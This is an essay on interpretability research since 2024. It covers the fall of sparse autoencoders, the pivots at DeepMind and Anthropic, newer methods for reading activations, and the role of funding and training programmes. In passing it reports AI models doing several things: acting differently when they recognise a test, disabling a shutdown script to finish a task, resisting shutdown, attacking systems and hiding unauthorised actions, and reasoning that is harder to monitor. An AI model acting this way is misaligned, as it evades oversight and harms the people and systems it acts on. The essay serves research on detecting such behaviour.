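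Such a search is almost certain to find something. If a researcher tested 200 components that had nothing to do with the reviews, about ten would pass by chance. A standard correction for the number of tests removes most of these false findings. But a result can be far better than chance and still no better than the same analysis of a random network would give, as with many of the description scores that Heap and colleagues measured. The correction doesn't remove these results, so the researcher has to compare them with results from a random network.

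*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes several sources of error. An estimate may change with the dataset or the random seed. Even the best explanation of the chosen type may fit the network badly. Researchers may also claim something they didn't measure, for example by treating a probe's success as proof that the network uses a concept. The paper focuses mostly on cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, because collecting more of the same data won't show which is right. SAEs have this problem when dictionaries of different sizes give different but plausible accounts of the same activations.

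The remedy it proposes is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its mistakes. The error of an explanation e would then be

error(e) = the average, over those questions, of the distance between e's answer and the network's

They would report this error with its uncertainty and compare the explanation with suitable alternatives. Comparison with a network whose weights are all random shows whether the result depends on training, and comparison with a network that has one random block shows whether it depends on that block. Stating the questions first might also have narrowed the disagreement between Marks and Nanda, which was largely about what a good SAE should be able to do.

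Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a related proposal based on neuroscientists' experience. They want researchers to establish separately that information is present in a network, that the network uses it, what job a component does, and how the components work together. Experiments on zebra finches show why these steps differ. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops a bird from singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers its song. The silencing experiment alone would suggest that the region is essential for singing, but the sudden silencing had also disrupted other circuits.

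By this standard, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed that a feature could affect Claude's behaviour, but not what the feature normally does. Hu and colleagues also argue that the choice between neurons, features and larger groups of units should itself be a hypothesis. They cite evidence that separately trained SAEs can learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces, so a group of features may be a more reliable unit than any one of them. This advice would have given researchers in 2023 a reason to keep testing neurons alongside SAEs. But both papers are mainly arguments about method, and neither shows that researchers who follow its rules make better discoveries.

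### What remains of the case for SAEs

The case against using current SAEs to detect known concepts is strong, partly because people with different interests reached the same conclusion. The AxBench team develops rival methods. Nanda was the senior author of the probing study and worked on DeepMind's test, and his team had built the SAEs that all three studies used. Someone with labelled examples of a concept should normally start with an ordinary probe, which takes less compute and usually works better. Someone who wants to steer a model should start with a prompt.

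The evidence is worse for enumerative safety, the hope of guaranteeing a model's behaviour from a complete list of its features. The smaller SAEs that Leask and colleagues tested missed concepts, most designs in the artificial-data experiment missed rare ones, and DeepMind's SAEs lost information about harmful intent. TopK's success on the easier artificial data shows that a better design can make a large difference, but a better design wouldn't settle which dictionary size is right.

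High description scores are no longer enough to show that a method has found what a network learned. This also applies to scores for neurons, such as the 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for their descriptions. Running the same test on a randomized copy of their model would show how much of that accuracy depends on training. Their experiments on removing neurons are less open to this objection.

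Researchers do not yet know whether SAEs are the best available tool for discovering unknown concepts, because nobody has compared them with good alternatives on enough tasks of that kind. The tests also provide little evidence about the much larger models that AI companies sell. The results therefore gave researchers good reason in 2025 to stop using SAEs as detectors, but not to stop using them for discovery.

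## Researchers' own accounts of changing course

By March 2025, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had performed worse than simpler methods in several careful tests. Two of the laboratories that had committed to SAEs a year earlier have since publicly explained why they changed course. These statements are the most direct evidence of the researchers' reasons, which dates and publication counts don't show.

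Researchers' accounts of why they changed course can easily be wrong. People misremember when their doubts began, and few would write that they changed direction because a rival did. The researchers also work for companies that benefit more from some kinds of research than others. An account deserves more trust when it matches what the researcher wrote earlier or reflects badly on them.

### Google DeepMind puts SAEs aside

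In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give basic SAE research a lower priority for now. They had just found that SAE classifiers were worse than an ordinary probe at recognising harmful requests. They called these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own".

The team worried more about the overall pattern. Other researchers had reported poor results for SAEs in other kinds of probing, in steering, and in unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a model). The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved simple concepts. The team accepted that no single failure meant much, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But they thought clear wins should have been easier to find if SAEs were a big advance.

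All these reasons concern evidence, and none depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. The account is also awkward for the people who gave it. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and reported that they had been wrong to predict that SAE classifiers would cope better with unfamiliar data.

They speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs, but they planned to keep using them to investigate puzzling behaviour and said they might return to the research if someone fixed the main flaws. In the meantime they would study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and the differences between related models.

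### The pragmatic position

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues announced a larger change. The team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and taken up what it called pragmatic interpretability. Its overall purpose was to help bring about a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

A pragmatic project starts with a goal that matters for this purpose, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. The researchers then choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that measures progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompts, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team advises them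 to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found.

The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group calculated the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. Subtracting this direction while the model ran raised the rate to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this very simple method. The direction may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it may have caused the misaligned behaviour rather than revealing it, but the DeepMind team thought this unlikely.

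In another example, researchers did not use the model's internals. Models had been seen disabling a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. DeepMind's team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown did, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with a clarified prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.

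### Evidence and urgency in DeepMind's reasons

The team bases part of its case on its experience with SAEs. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The team had been trying to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned much more once it began asking what people could do with SAEs.

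The written record supports this recollection, since the team compared its 2024 SAE design only with other SAEs.

The team also described technical obstacles to complete reverse engineering. SAEs still left large errors in their reconstructions. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first part did. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use software tools, so there is far more to explain than a single predicted word. The team also listed superposition, which is best known as an explanation of why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata has since called that explanation wrong.

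The team also cited urgency. It wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the possibility of AGI within two to five years. But it said it would still want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away, because research progresses faster when people can tell whether it is working. Someone who expects AGI much later could therefore accept the argument for proxy tasks without sharing the team's urgency.

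The team also responded to the suspicion that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google. It said that it had a lot of autonomy and that people outside AI companies had argued for much the same approach. The second point is the better answer because readers can check it. Still, an employer can influence research without giving orders. The team acknowledged that access to Google's best models and their training data affects which projects it chooses, and this access makes some questions much easier to study than others.

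### Anthropic's reasons a year later

Lindsey gave more weight to immediate needs when he described the change at Anthropic in December 2026. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators needed to know what a model was representing internally when it acted, and what had led to its decision.

Reading a model's written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey concluded that the need for tools to inspect activations directly had become more urgent.

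He also cited results. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text was working well enough to support some of Anthropic's monitors, though not well enough to be the main defence. It is hard to tell how much each kind of reason mattered, because a company that has to explain its models' misbehaviour to the public would want its interpretability team to help even if reverse engineering were going well.

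In 2025 DeepMind's team found models' written reasoning surprisingly informative, which was an argument for simple methods. Anthropic's team saw a reason to look inside the model in 2026, because it feared that written reasoning was becoming less informative. Both teams could be right, since the models had changed in between.

Anthropic announced its change of course after DeepMind did, but each team said its priorities had already shifted over the previous year, so the order of the announcements doesn't show who moved first. DeepMind's main example was work by Lindsey's group, and Smith and his co-authors named Lindsey among the people who had influenced them. They said the groups differed on objective tasks, which Lindsey's group found useful for a final check but not much help during exploration. The influence ran in both directions, which makes it harder to say that one laboratory simply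 copied the other.

### The case for staying ambitious

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of SAEs on GPT-4, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* on the same forum. Readers' votes gave it a score of 168, compared with 151 for the post by Smith and his co-authors, so not all readers sided with DeepMind.

In a comment on DeepMind's post, one reader argued that researchers who plan around a project's likely impact will miss the most important discoveries. The reader asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. DeepMind's team thought the reader might be right. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research the field needed, but they wanted some to continue. They expected too many people to choose it anyway, because many researchers find it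 the most appealing kind of work.

Whether that is true depends on how many people were working on each approach, which the team admitted was hard to judge. An overview of AI safety research roughly estimates the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers under *Reverse engineering* and 30 to 60 under *Other interpretability*, which includes pragmatic work. These figures fit the team's impression, but the boundary between the two entries is blurry. Lee Sharkey, for example, appears in both.

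Chris Potts of Stanford University objected in 2026 that DeepMind's team had given an extremely ambitious goal only about four years, when one might expect it to take 40, or even 400. He accepts that aiming for smaller successes makes more sense for people whose main purpose is safety. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how soon AGI will arrive. If it is two to five years away, a 40-year programme will finish too late to help, but without such a deadline, four years of disappointing results are weak evidence about what the programme could eventually achieve.

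Potts had been sceptical about safety applications before DeepMind's announcement. In August 2025, he wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) that he still had no success story to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had used an analysis of its internal mechanisms for either step. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive hostile testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

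He advised the field to diversify away from AI safety, while DeepMind's team wanted more researchers to aim directly at safety. Both had noticed that interpretability had done less for safety than people had hoped, though the team could point to the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a partial success.

Garriga argues in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that people overcorrected when they gave up on SAEs. He describes meeting people who told him that SAEs don't work and implied that he should study something else. SAEs had not helped in his own research, so he wasn't defending past work, and he accepted that they still explain only about 80% of the variation in activations. But he thinks that finding a model's concepts is the only route to full understanding and that SAEs are the best attempt so far.

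Garriga also reinterprets one of the negative results, the finding by Heap and colleagues that descriptions of SAE features scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones. He takes this mainly as a sign that automatic descriptions are poor, and expects them to improve as the AI models that write them improve. That is a fair reading, but it means the scores don't support SAEs as they had seemed to. He suggests several possible improvements to SAEs, such as using earlier words in a text to help choose which features should be active, but doesn't report testing them.

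DeepMind's decision lost its qualifications as others repeated it, and his account is an example. He says the team stopped work on SAEs and turned to probes, but Smith and colleagues had said they were not committing to giving up on SAEs, and they did not list probes among their new directions. Three weeks after the December announcement, DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the team's public collection of SAEs.

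### Whether critics counted before insiders agreed

Potts makes a more serious charge about the field as a whole. He says that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs, and that opinion then changed with shocking speed. He compares the reaction to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are only good for cutting curves. If he is right, prominent people's choices mattered more than results, which is a sign of herding.

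| Date | Event | People behind it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Casper complains that Anthropic has not shown that SAEs can compete with other methods | Outside critic |
| August 2024 | Potts calls the convergence on SAEs premature | Outside critic |
| January 2025 | Sharkey and colleagues publish a review that includes a list of flaws in SAEs | Many groups, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
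| Early 2025 | Tests of SAEs on random networks, and comparisons with probes and prompts | Mostly outsiders, but Nanda was senior author of the probing study |
| March 2025 | DeepMind's team reports its own negative results and gives SAEs a lower priority | Insiders |
| March 2025 | Anthropic publishes research with transcoders, a related method | Insiders |

Potts and Garriga disagree about the value of SAEs, but both date the turning point to DeepMind's March post. Others had also reported negative results, and the post's were not clearly the strongest, so its reception supports Potts. The criticism of 2024 also had little visible effect at the time, and systematic comparisons didn't appear until 2025.

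Critics in 2024 mostly offered arguments, and the strongest experimental evidence came out only weeks or months before opinion turned. Researchers who were waiting for results could therefore have been persuaded by the evidence in March 2025, regardless of who published it. It would help to know how many had already changed their minds in February, but nobody seems to have asked.

Outside results also influenced the DeepMind team. In March, Smith and colleagues said their own experiment wouldn't have been enough by itself, and cited the steering results in AxBench, which Potts co-wrote. In December the team thanked Casper, Potts and others for making many of its points earlier and influencing its thinking. Such thanks are weak evidence of influence, but the March citations were among the team's stated reasons. The evidence therefore fits a narrower version of Potts's claim, in which outsiders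 helped persuade a prominent team and that team's decision then persuaded many others.

That would still be a weakness in how the field judged evidence, but some extra attention to the team was reasonable. It had trained the SAEs used in the main tests and had good reason to want them to succeed, so readers could learn something from its disappointment that they couldn't learn from a rival's criticism.

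Insiders and outsiders also soon overlapped. Josh Engels, second author on the critical probing study, co-wrote DeepMind's December announcement. The study's first author, Subhash Kantamneni, had joined Anthropic by May 2026 and helped lead work on one of the methods that drew attention after SAEs.

### Where researchers went next

**Transcoders and attribution graphs.** An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself. A transcoder uses similar sparse features to predict a component's output from its input, so its features can stand for steps in a calculation:

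y′ = W_D f(W_E x + c) + b

Here x is the component's input and y′ is the prediction of its output. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another between a prompt and the model's answer. Anthropic published two papers on this approach in March 2025 on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began that line. Other researchers soon tried to reproduce the approach on a mechanism they already understood, as in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

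Some researchers returned to plain probes, the baseline that had beaten SAEs. DeepMind's team was surprised at how well these detected harmful requests, and expected probes to be useful for monitoring leading models with little compute.

**Activation oracles** are language models that answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. *LatentQA* describes an early version, trained on activations paired with questions and answers. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name, found that first training the oracles on a related task, reconstructing text from activations, improved their answers. Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, so it is uncertain how far to trust its answers to other questions.

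**Natural language autoencoders.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided the need for known answers by training two copies of a model together. One writes a description z of an activation h, and the other tries to rebuild h from z alone. They measured success as

fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − h′‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h′ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 after training.

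The descriptions helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the auditors to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In a separate test, AI agents with these descriptions were better than those with other tools at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved.

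However, the training only requires a description to help the second copy rebuild the activation, not to be true, and some descriptions include false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. When the researchers replaced a rabbit with a mouse in a description and steered the model accordingly, the model's rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

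In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read out concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table showing how a small change in each number in one layer would affect each number in a later layer. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get a fixed conversion from a layer's activations to words. The researchers used it to find evidence of a small set of representations that a model can report and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. Some of this reasoning never appeared in the model's output.

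Averaging every position equally lets a few noisy ones spoil the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey therefore sorted the activations into clusters, calculated a separate table for each and learned how much weight to give it. The weighting mostly served to discard bad clusters. Their version was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. It also used layer-wise relevance propagation, the saliency method that had helped Arora and colleagues find small circuits of neurons.

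### A spread of bets or the next crowd

Researchers who left SAEs went in different directions. According to Garriga, Sharkey's group gave them up for theoretical reasons and began breaking down a network's weights instead of its activations. Cammarata and his colleagues returned to neurons, and became more hopeful about full understanding only weeks before Anthropic's team announced that it had moved away from that goal. Some researchers kept working on SAEs, including Der, Kamath and Thompson, who were developing a new kind in Anthropic's fellowship programme in June 2026.

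Shone and Dunlap wrote in November 2026 that most current tools use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words. That is more variety than Potts remembers from 2024.

The methods are less varied than they look in a list, because related methods may fail together. DeepMind's team found that transcoders had similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both rely on a language model to write the explanation, which can be plausible but wrong. Anthropic developed both natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, and several of the same people worked on each. It also released code or trained models that make its methods easy to adopt.

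Methods that describe activations in words seem the most likely to attract the next crowd. Researchers who adopt them wouldn't necessarily be imitating Anthropic, since another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a very similar pair of models at about the same time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared their method with baselines on an auditing task in the paper that introduced it, whereas systematic tests of SAEs against probes and prompts came more than a year after the first reports of SAEs on language models. But they ran the test themselves, on a deliberately misaligned model that one of them, Marks, had helped create, so an independent comparison on other models would be a better reason to adopt the method.

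## Funding and jobs

Google DeepMind and Anthropic could change the direction of interpretability research by changing their own plans, partly because they employ so many interpretability researchers. By its own figures, Anthropic's interpretability team accounted for about a third of the field's full-time jobs in April 2024, when scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was one of the team's major priorities. Most of the team may have preferred to work on SAEs anyway, but someone who wanted to work on another method had fewer places to apply, however strong the evidence for that method.

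In theoretical models where researchers compete for credit, some voluntarily leave a crowded method. Real researchers can do that only if someone pays them while they work on the alternative. Governments, foundations and investors have all funded interpretability outside the large laboratories, and their published plans show what they asked for. It is much harder to tell what researchers would have done without the money. A good test would compare the methods used two years later by applicants who narrowly won a grant and applicants who narrowly missed one, but nobody seems to have done this for interpretability.

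### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, formulated a four-year programme on explainable AI in 2015 and began it in 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams worked on AI systems that could explain their decisions, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three strategies the agency had in mind. A team could modify a deep network so that it learned more understandable features or generated explanations. It could replace an opaque model with a more structured one, such as a list of rules. Or it could treat any model as a black box, study how its outputs depended on its inputs, and infer a simpler model that behaved roughly the same way. DARPA wanted a portfolio so that later developers would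 have more designs to choose from.

The teams' plans differed. A group led by the University of California, Berkeley, worked on networks that produced explanations of their own behaviour, and planned to demonstrate them on driving and the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers at the company Charles River Analytics looked inside trained networks for user-defined concepts, then systematically included or removed them to learn how each one affected the network's behaviour. Many mechanistic researchers now do something similar with probes and steering.

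DARPA also required tests with users, who would do a task with the system's explanations, without them, and with only part of each explanation. The teams would compare these results with those from an ordinary system that couldn't produce explanations. The researchers would measure whether users were satisfied, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well they performed the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

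In the first phase, however, each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiments within a shared framework. If one team's explanations help people sort videos and another's help them supervise a simulated drone, it is hard to tell which method is better. The programme could support several methods without giving researchers much reason to choose between them.

DARPA's explainable AI program covered a range of methods, but its purpose was narrower. It was meant for people such as intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to accept a system's recommendation. An explanation that satisfies an analyst may not help a safety researcher who suspects that a model is hiding something. DARPA settled much of the program's design early. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for possible bidders in August 2016, already outlined the kinds of model,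 the interface, the psychology and the evaluation. The briefing came two years before the randomization tests on saliency maps and six before the toy models of superposition.

The programme doesn't seem to have made user studies more common in the wider field. In the conference papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, the share with user studies stayed at about 20% from 2014 to 2020. DARPA paid for few of those papers, though, and its influence may have come later or appeared in other publications.

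### Grants for departures from SAEs

Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, published *A Call for AI Safety Research* in February 2025 and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. The funding on offer ranged from small grants for using commercial models up to seed money for new research organisations. An accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), covers 21 topics, several of them on interpretability, and marks those the funder particularly wanted and those for which it set a high bar. In the guide, "white-box" methods use a model's internals, while "black-box" methods use only its inputs and outputs.

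| Topic | Priority | What applicants had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Favoured | Compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods on the task |
| Activation monitoring, mainly with probes | Ordinary | Compare with strong baselines, such as a language model prompted or fine-tuned to do the same job |
| Finding feature representations | Ordinary | Say which weakness of SAEs and related methods the project would address |
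| Toy models | Ordinary | Name the puzzle about language models to be explained, or show that the toy model would be informative |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | – |

The third topic is the clearest case of a funder trying to spread researchers out. Open Philanthropy called SAEs and their descendants a significant breakthrough, but listed several flaws and noted that many people were already modifying them. It wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape", so it preferred proposals that departed substantially from existing techniques, if applicants gave good reasons. Its suggestions included looking for concepts that a network doesn't store as single directions, and breaking down a network's weights instead of its activations.

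Open Philanthropy's offer follows Kitcher's reasoning about neglected routes, except that a funder can pay researchers to spread across methods instead of relying on their desire for credit. Open Philanthropy made the offer a month before Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving SAEs a lower priority, so the offer was not a reaction to that announcement.

The rules on baselines addressed the other main complaint about SAE research. The funder made comparisons with baselines a condition of eligibility in early 2025, when researchers were only beginning to publish systematic comparisons of SAEs with probes and prompts. The guide cites a study by Durmus and colleagues in which steering with SAE features reduced bias no better than prompting did. The funder also recommended a version of the randomization test to applicants who planned to use powerful probes. They could train the same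 probe on shuffled labels, or on the activations of a randomized model, and check that it did worse.

Open Philanthropy recommended that applicants with new ways of finding features use suitable tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs. This may have worked against the variety of methods it wanted. Such tests make it easier to compare a new method with SAEs, but they measure what SAE researchers thought worth measuring, and a method that breaks down weights may have no list of activation features to score. The recommendation applied only "if appropriate", so applicants could skip tests that didn't fit their method.

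The call also discouraged work on designing networks that are easier to understand. This was one of the high-bar topics, which Open Philanthropy advised applicants to avoid if they had an alternative. Sharkey and colleagues count interpretability by design as one of three main threads in the field's history, and say it is still active. The call therefore reduced support for changing how developers build networks, while widening the choice of methods for studying finished ones.

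All this shows what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. Whether the funding changed anyone's method depends on who applied, who got money, and what they would have done without it. A researcher who already disliked SAEs could have written a strong application without changing any plans, though the grant might still have mattered by letting them continue their work.

Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, helped to shape the discussion before it offered money for particular projects. The safety organisation Apollo Research produced the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues for Schmidt Sciences. Six of the 29 authors, including both lead authors, worked at Apollo, and the others came from companies, universities and independent groups. The review argued that current methods for dividing a network into parts lacked solid theoretical foundations. Apollo's team had an interest in that conclusion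 because it was developing a rival method at the time, although the co-authors included people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind who had worked on SAEs.

Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for one to three years. The goal of this pilot programme was to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. A call that specifies a goal like this leaves applicants free to use neurons, probes or something new. Much like Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach, it probably favours methods that can produce a detector within three years over those that need ten years of theory first.

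### Goodfire, a company with several methods

Investors have put far more money into the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A*, it raised $7 million in its first round and, in April 2025, $50 million from investors including Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That round was nearly four times what Open Philanthropy had expected to spend on all 21 of its topics, though a company also has to pay for products and customer support.

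Goodfire published its first research post, on steering Llama 3 with SAEs, in September 2024, and released SAEs for two Llama models in January 2025. Since then its research has included methods that break down weights, studies of the curved shapes that related concepts can form in a network's activations, probes for tracing bad behaviour to training data, and work on models of DNA. The neuron studies by Cammarata and his colleagues came later in 2026. About half of Goodfire's posts from the first six months of that year are labelled "fundamental research".

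The company also kept using SAEs after some researchers had given up on them. In October 2025, seven months after Google DeepMind's negative results, the company described a system for the Japanese company Rakuten that used SAE probes to find personal information in text. A customer with a working product has little reason to care whether researchers still favor the method behind it, and may also have little reason to pay for a better one.

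Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced its 2026 funding round, gives two commercial uses for interpretability: shaping and monitoring models, and extracting scientific knowledge from them. Its examples are halving the rate at which a language model made things up, and finding a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by another company, Prima Mente. These uses help explain how one company can support several methods, because a biologist who wants to know what a model has discovered has different needs from a developer who wants to stop it inventing facts.

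Goodfire says it will keep investing in basic research because the field would not exist without it. It is unclear whether investors will keep paying for that research if the products disappoint, because the record so far covers little more than two years, and money for AI was plentiful throughout.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire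 reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own.

On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire and three other outside groups, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, but Goodfire will also publish some as the work goes on.

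Apollo's terms are more like those of an outside inspector. It will send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

It is too early to know how this will affect Goodfire's choice of methods. Tools that produce results while a training run is still going are more useful for debugging it, so probes and quick readouts may get more attention than a slow breakdown of the whole network. But the published tests comparing SAEs with probes and prompts used small open models. If Goodfire can try several methods on OpenAI's models and publish the comparison, other researchers will learn something they couldn't have found out themselves.

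### Training programmes

Many newcomers start in programmes that match them with an experienced researcher for a few months. One of the best known is MATS, where newcomers apply to work with particular mentors. The MATS page *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* describes projects in the two mentors' stream that relate to a few of their interests, "if not build on them directly". Those interests include breaking down weights. Fellows usually get one or two hours a week alone with a mentor.

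Teaching newcomers the method their mentor uses is sensible. A mentor can give much better advice about a method they know well, and a newcomer with a few months to produce something needs working code and a problem of the right size. Fujimura found the same attractions in cancer research. But this arrangement also reproduces the mentors' existing mix of methods. If eight of a programme's ten mentors use SAEs and each mentor takes four people, 32 of the 40 newcomers will learn SAEs, even if a damaging result came out the week before they arrived.

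Students' topics can closely follow their mentor's, as Sharkey's students show. In 2023 he supervised Cunningham and colleagues on one of the first studies of SAEs in language models. By the time of the joint stream with Bushnaq, he had moved on from SAEs and the projects on offer were about other topics. Part of this is self-selection, since a newcomer who wants to work on SAEs will apply to someone else. Still, if no mentor works on a method, such programmes will bring almost no newcomers to it.

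A programme can support rival methods if its mentors disagree. Anthropic's fellowship did this in 2026, when Shone and Dunlap were studying neurons there while another group was developing a new kind of SAE. Potts remembers junior researchers in 2024 who couldn't imagine any approach except SAEs. A shortage of mentors using other methods would help explain that, but so would the publicity around the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Nobody has published the counts of mentors and projects that could distinguish between these explanations.

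### How minority methods survived

The best-documented minority method is parameter decomposition, which breaks down a network's weights. It is unusual because several of the people behind it had helped to make SAEs popular. It tries to write the full set of weights θ as a sum of components of the same size:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), Sharkey discusses three aims of the method. The components should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality), and each should be as simple as possible (simplicity). If a model needs only components P₁ and P₄ to name the capital of France, researchers should be able to remove all the others without changing that answer. These components are meant to be parts of the network's mechanism, whereas SAEs describe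 what passes through the network. Goodfire presents the method partly as a way to explain why features have the geometric arrangement they do, which SAEs leave unexplained.

The work has had two employers since its first publication.

| Date | Organisation | Work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Conjecture | Interim report on SAEs |
| May 2024 | Apollo Research | Another alternative to SAEs, the local interaction basis |
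| January 2025 | Apollo Research | First paper on parameter decomposition |
| June 2025 | Goodfire | A second version of the method |
| May 2026 | Goodfire | *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* |

Apollo posted the local interaction basis on 20 May 2024, one day before Anthropic published its SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, so the team was already looking for alternatives when enthusiasm for SAEs was close to its height. Apollo was in one respect an unlikely place to work on a neglected method, since it is better known for testing whether models deceive people. But Sharkey co-founded Apollo and was its chief strategy officer, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, and a founder can protect an unfashionable project in ways a junior employee can't.

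Sharkey had left Apollo by June 2025, and Goodfire published the second version of the method that month. The move allowed the work to continue with little visible interruption. According to Sharkey's list of posts, more than 15 months passed between the first paper and the one on language models. A student on a six-month placement could not have waited that long. The record shows who employed the researchers during this time, but not how much the work cost or what either employer asked for in return.

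Causal abstraction survived in a different way. Its researchers guess the steps of a network's calculation, then test the guess by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the guess is that it adds the first two and then the third. Researchers run it on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 6. They copy the activations that should hold the sum of the first two numbers from the second run into the first run. If the guess is right, the first run's answer changes from 6 to 12, because that sum is now 9 instead of 3.

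Atticus Geiger, who helped develop this approach, studied it in academia before SAEs became popular. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed him with a small research group called Pr(AI)²r. By May 2026, his work also appeared on Goodfire's research page. A method can survive for years in universities because professors don't need an employer's permission to keep studying it, although they still need grants and students.

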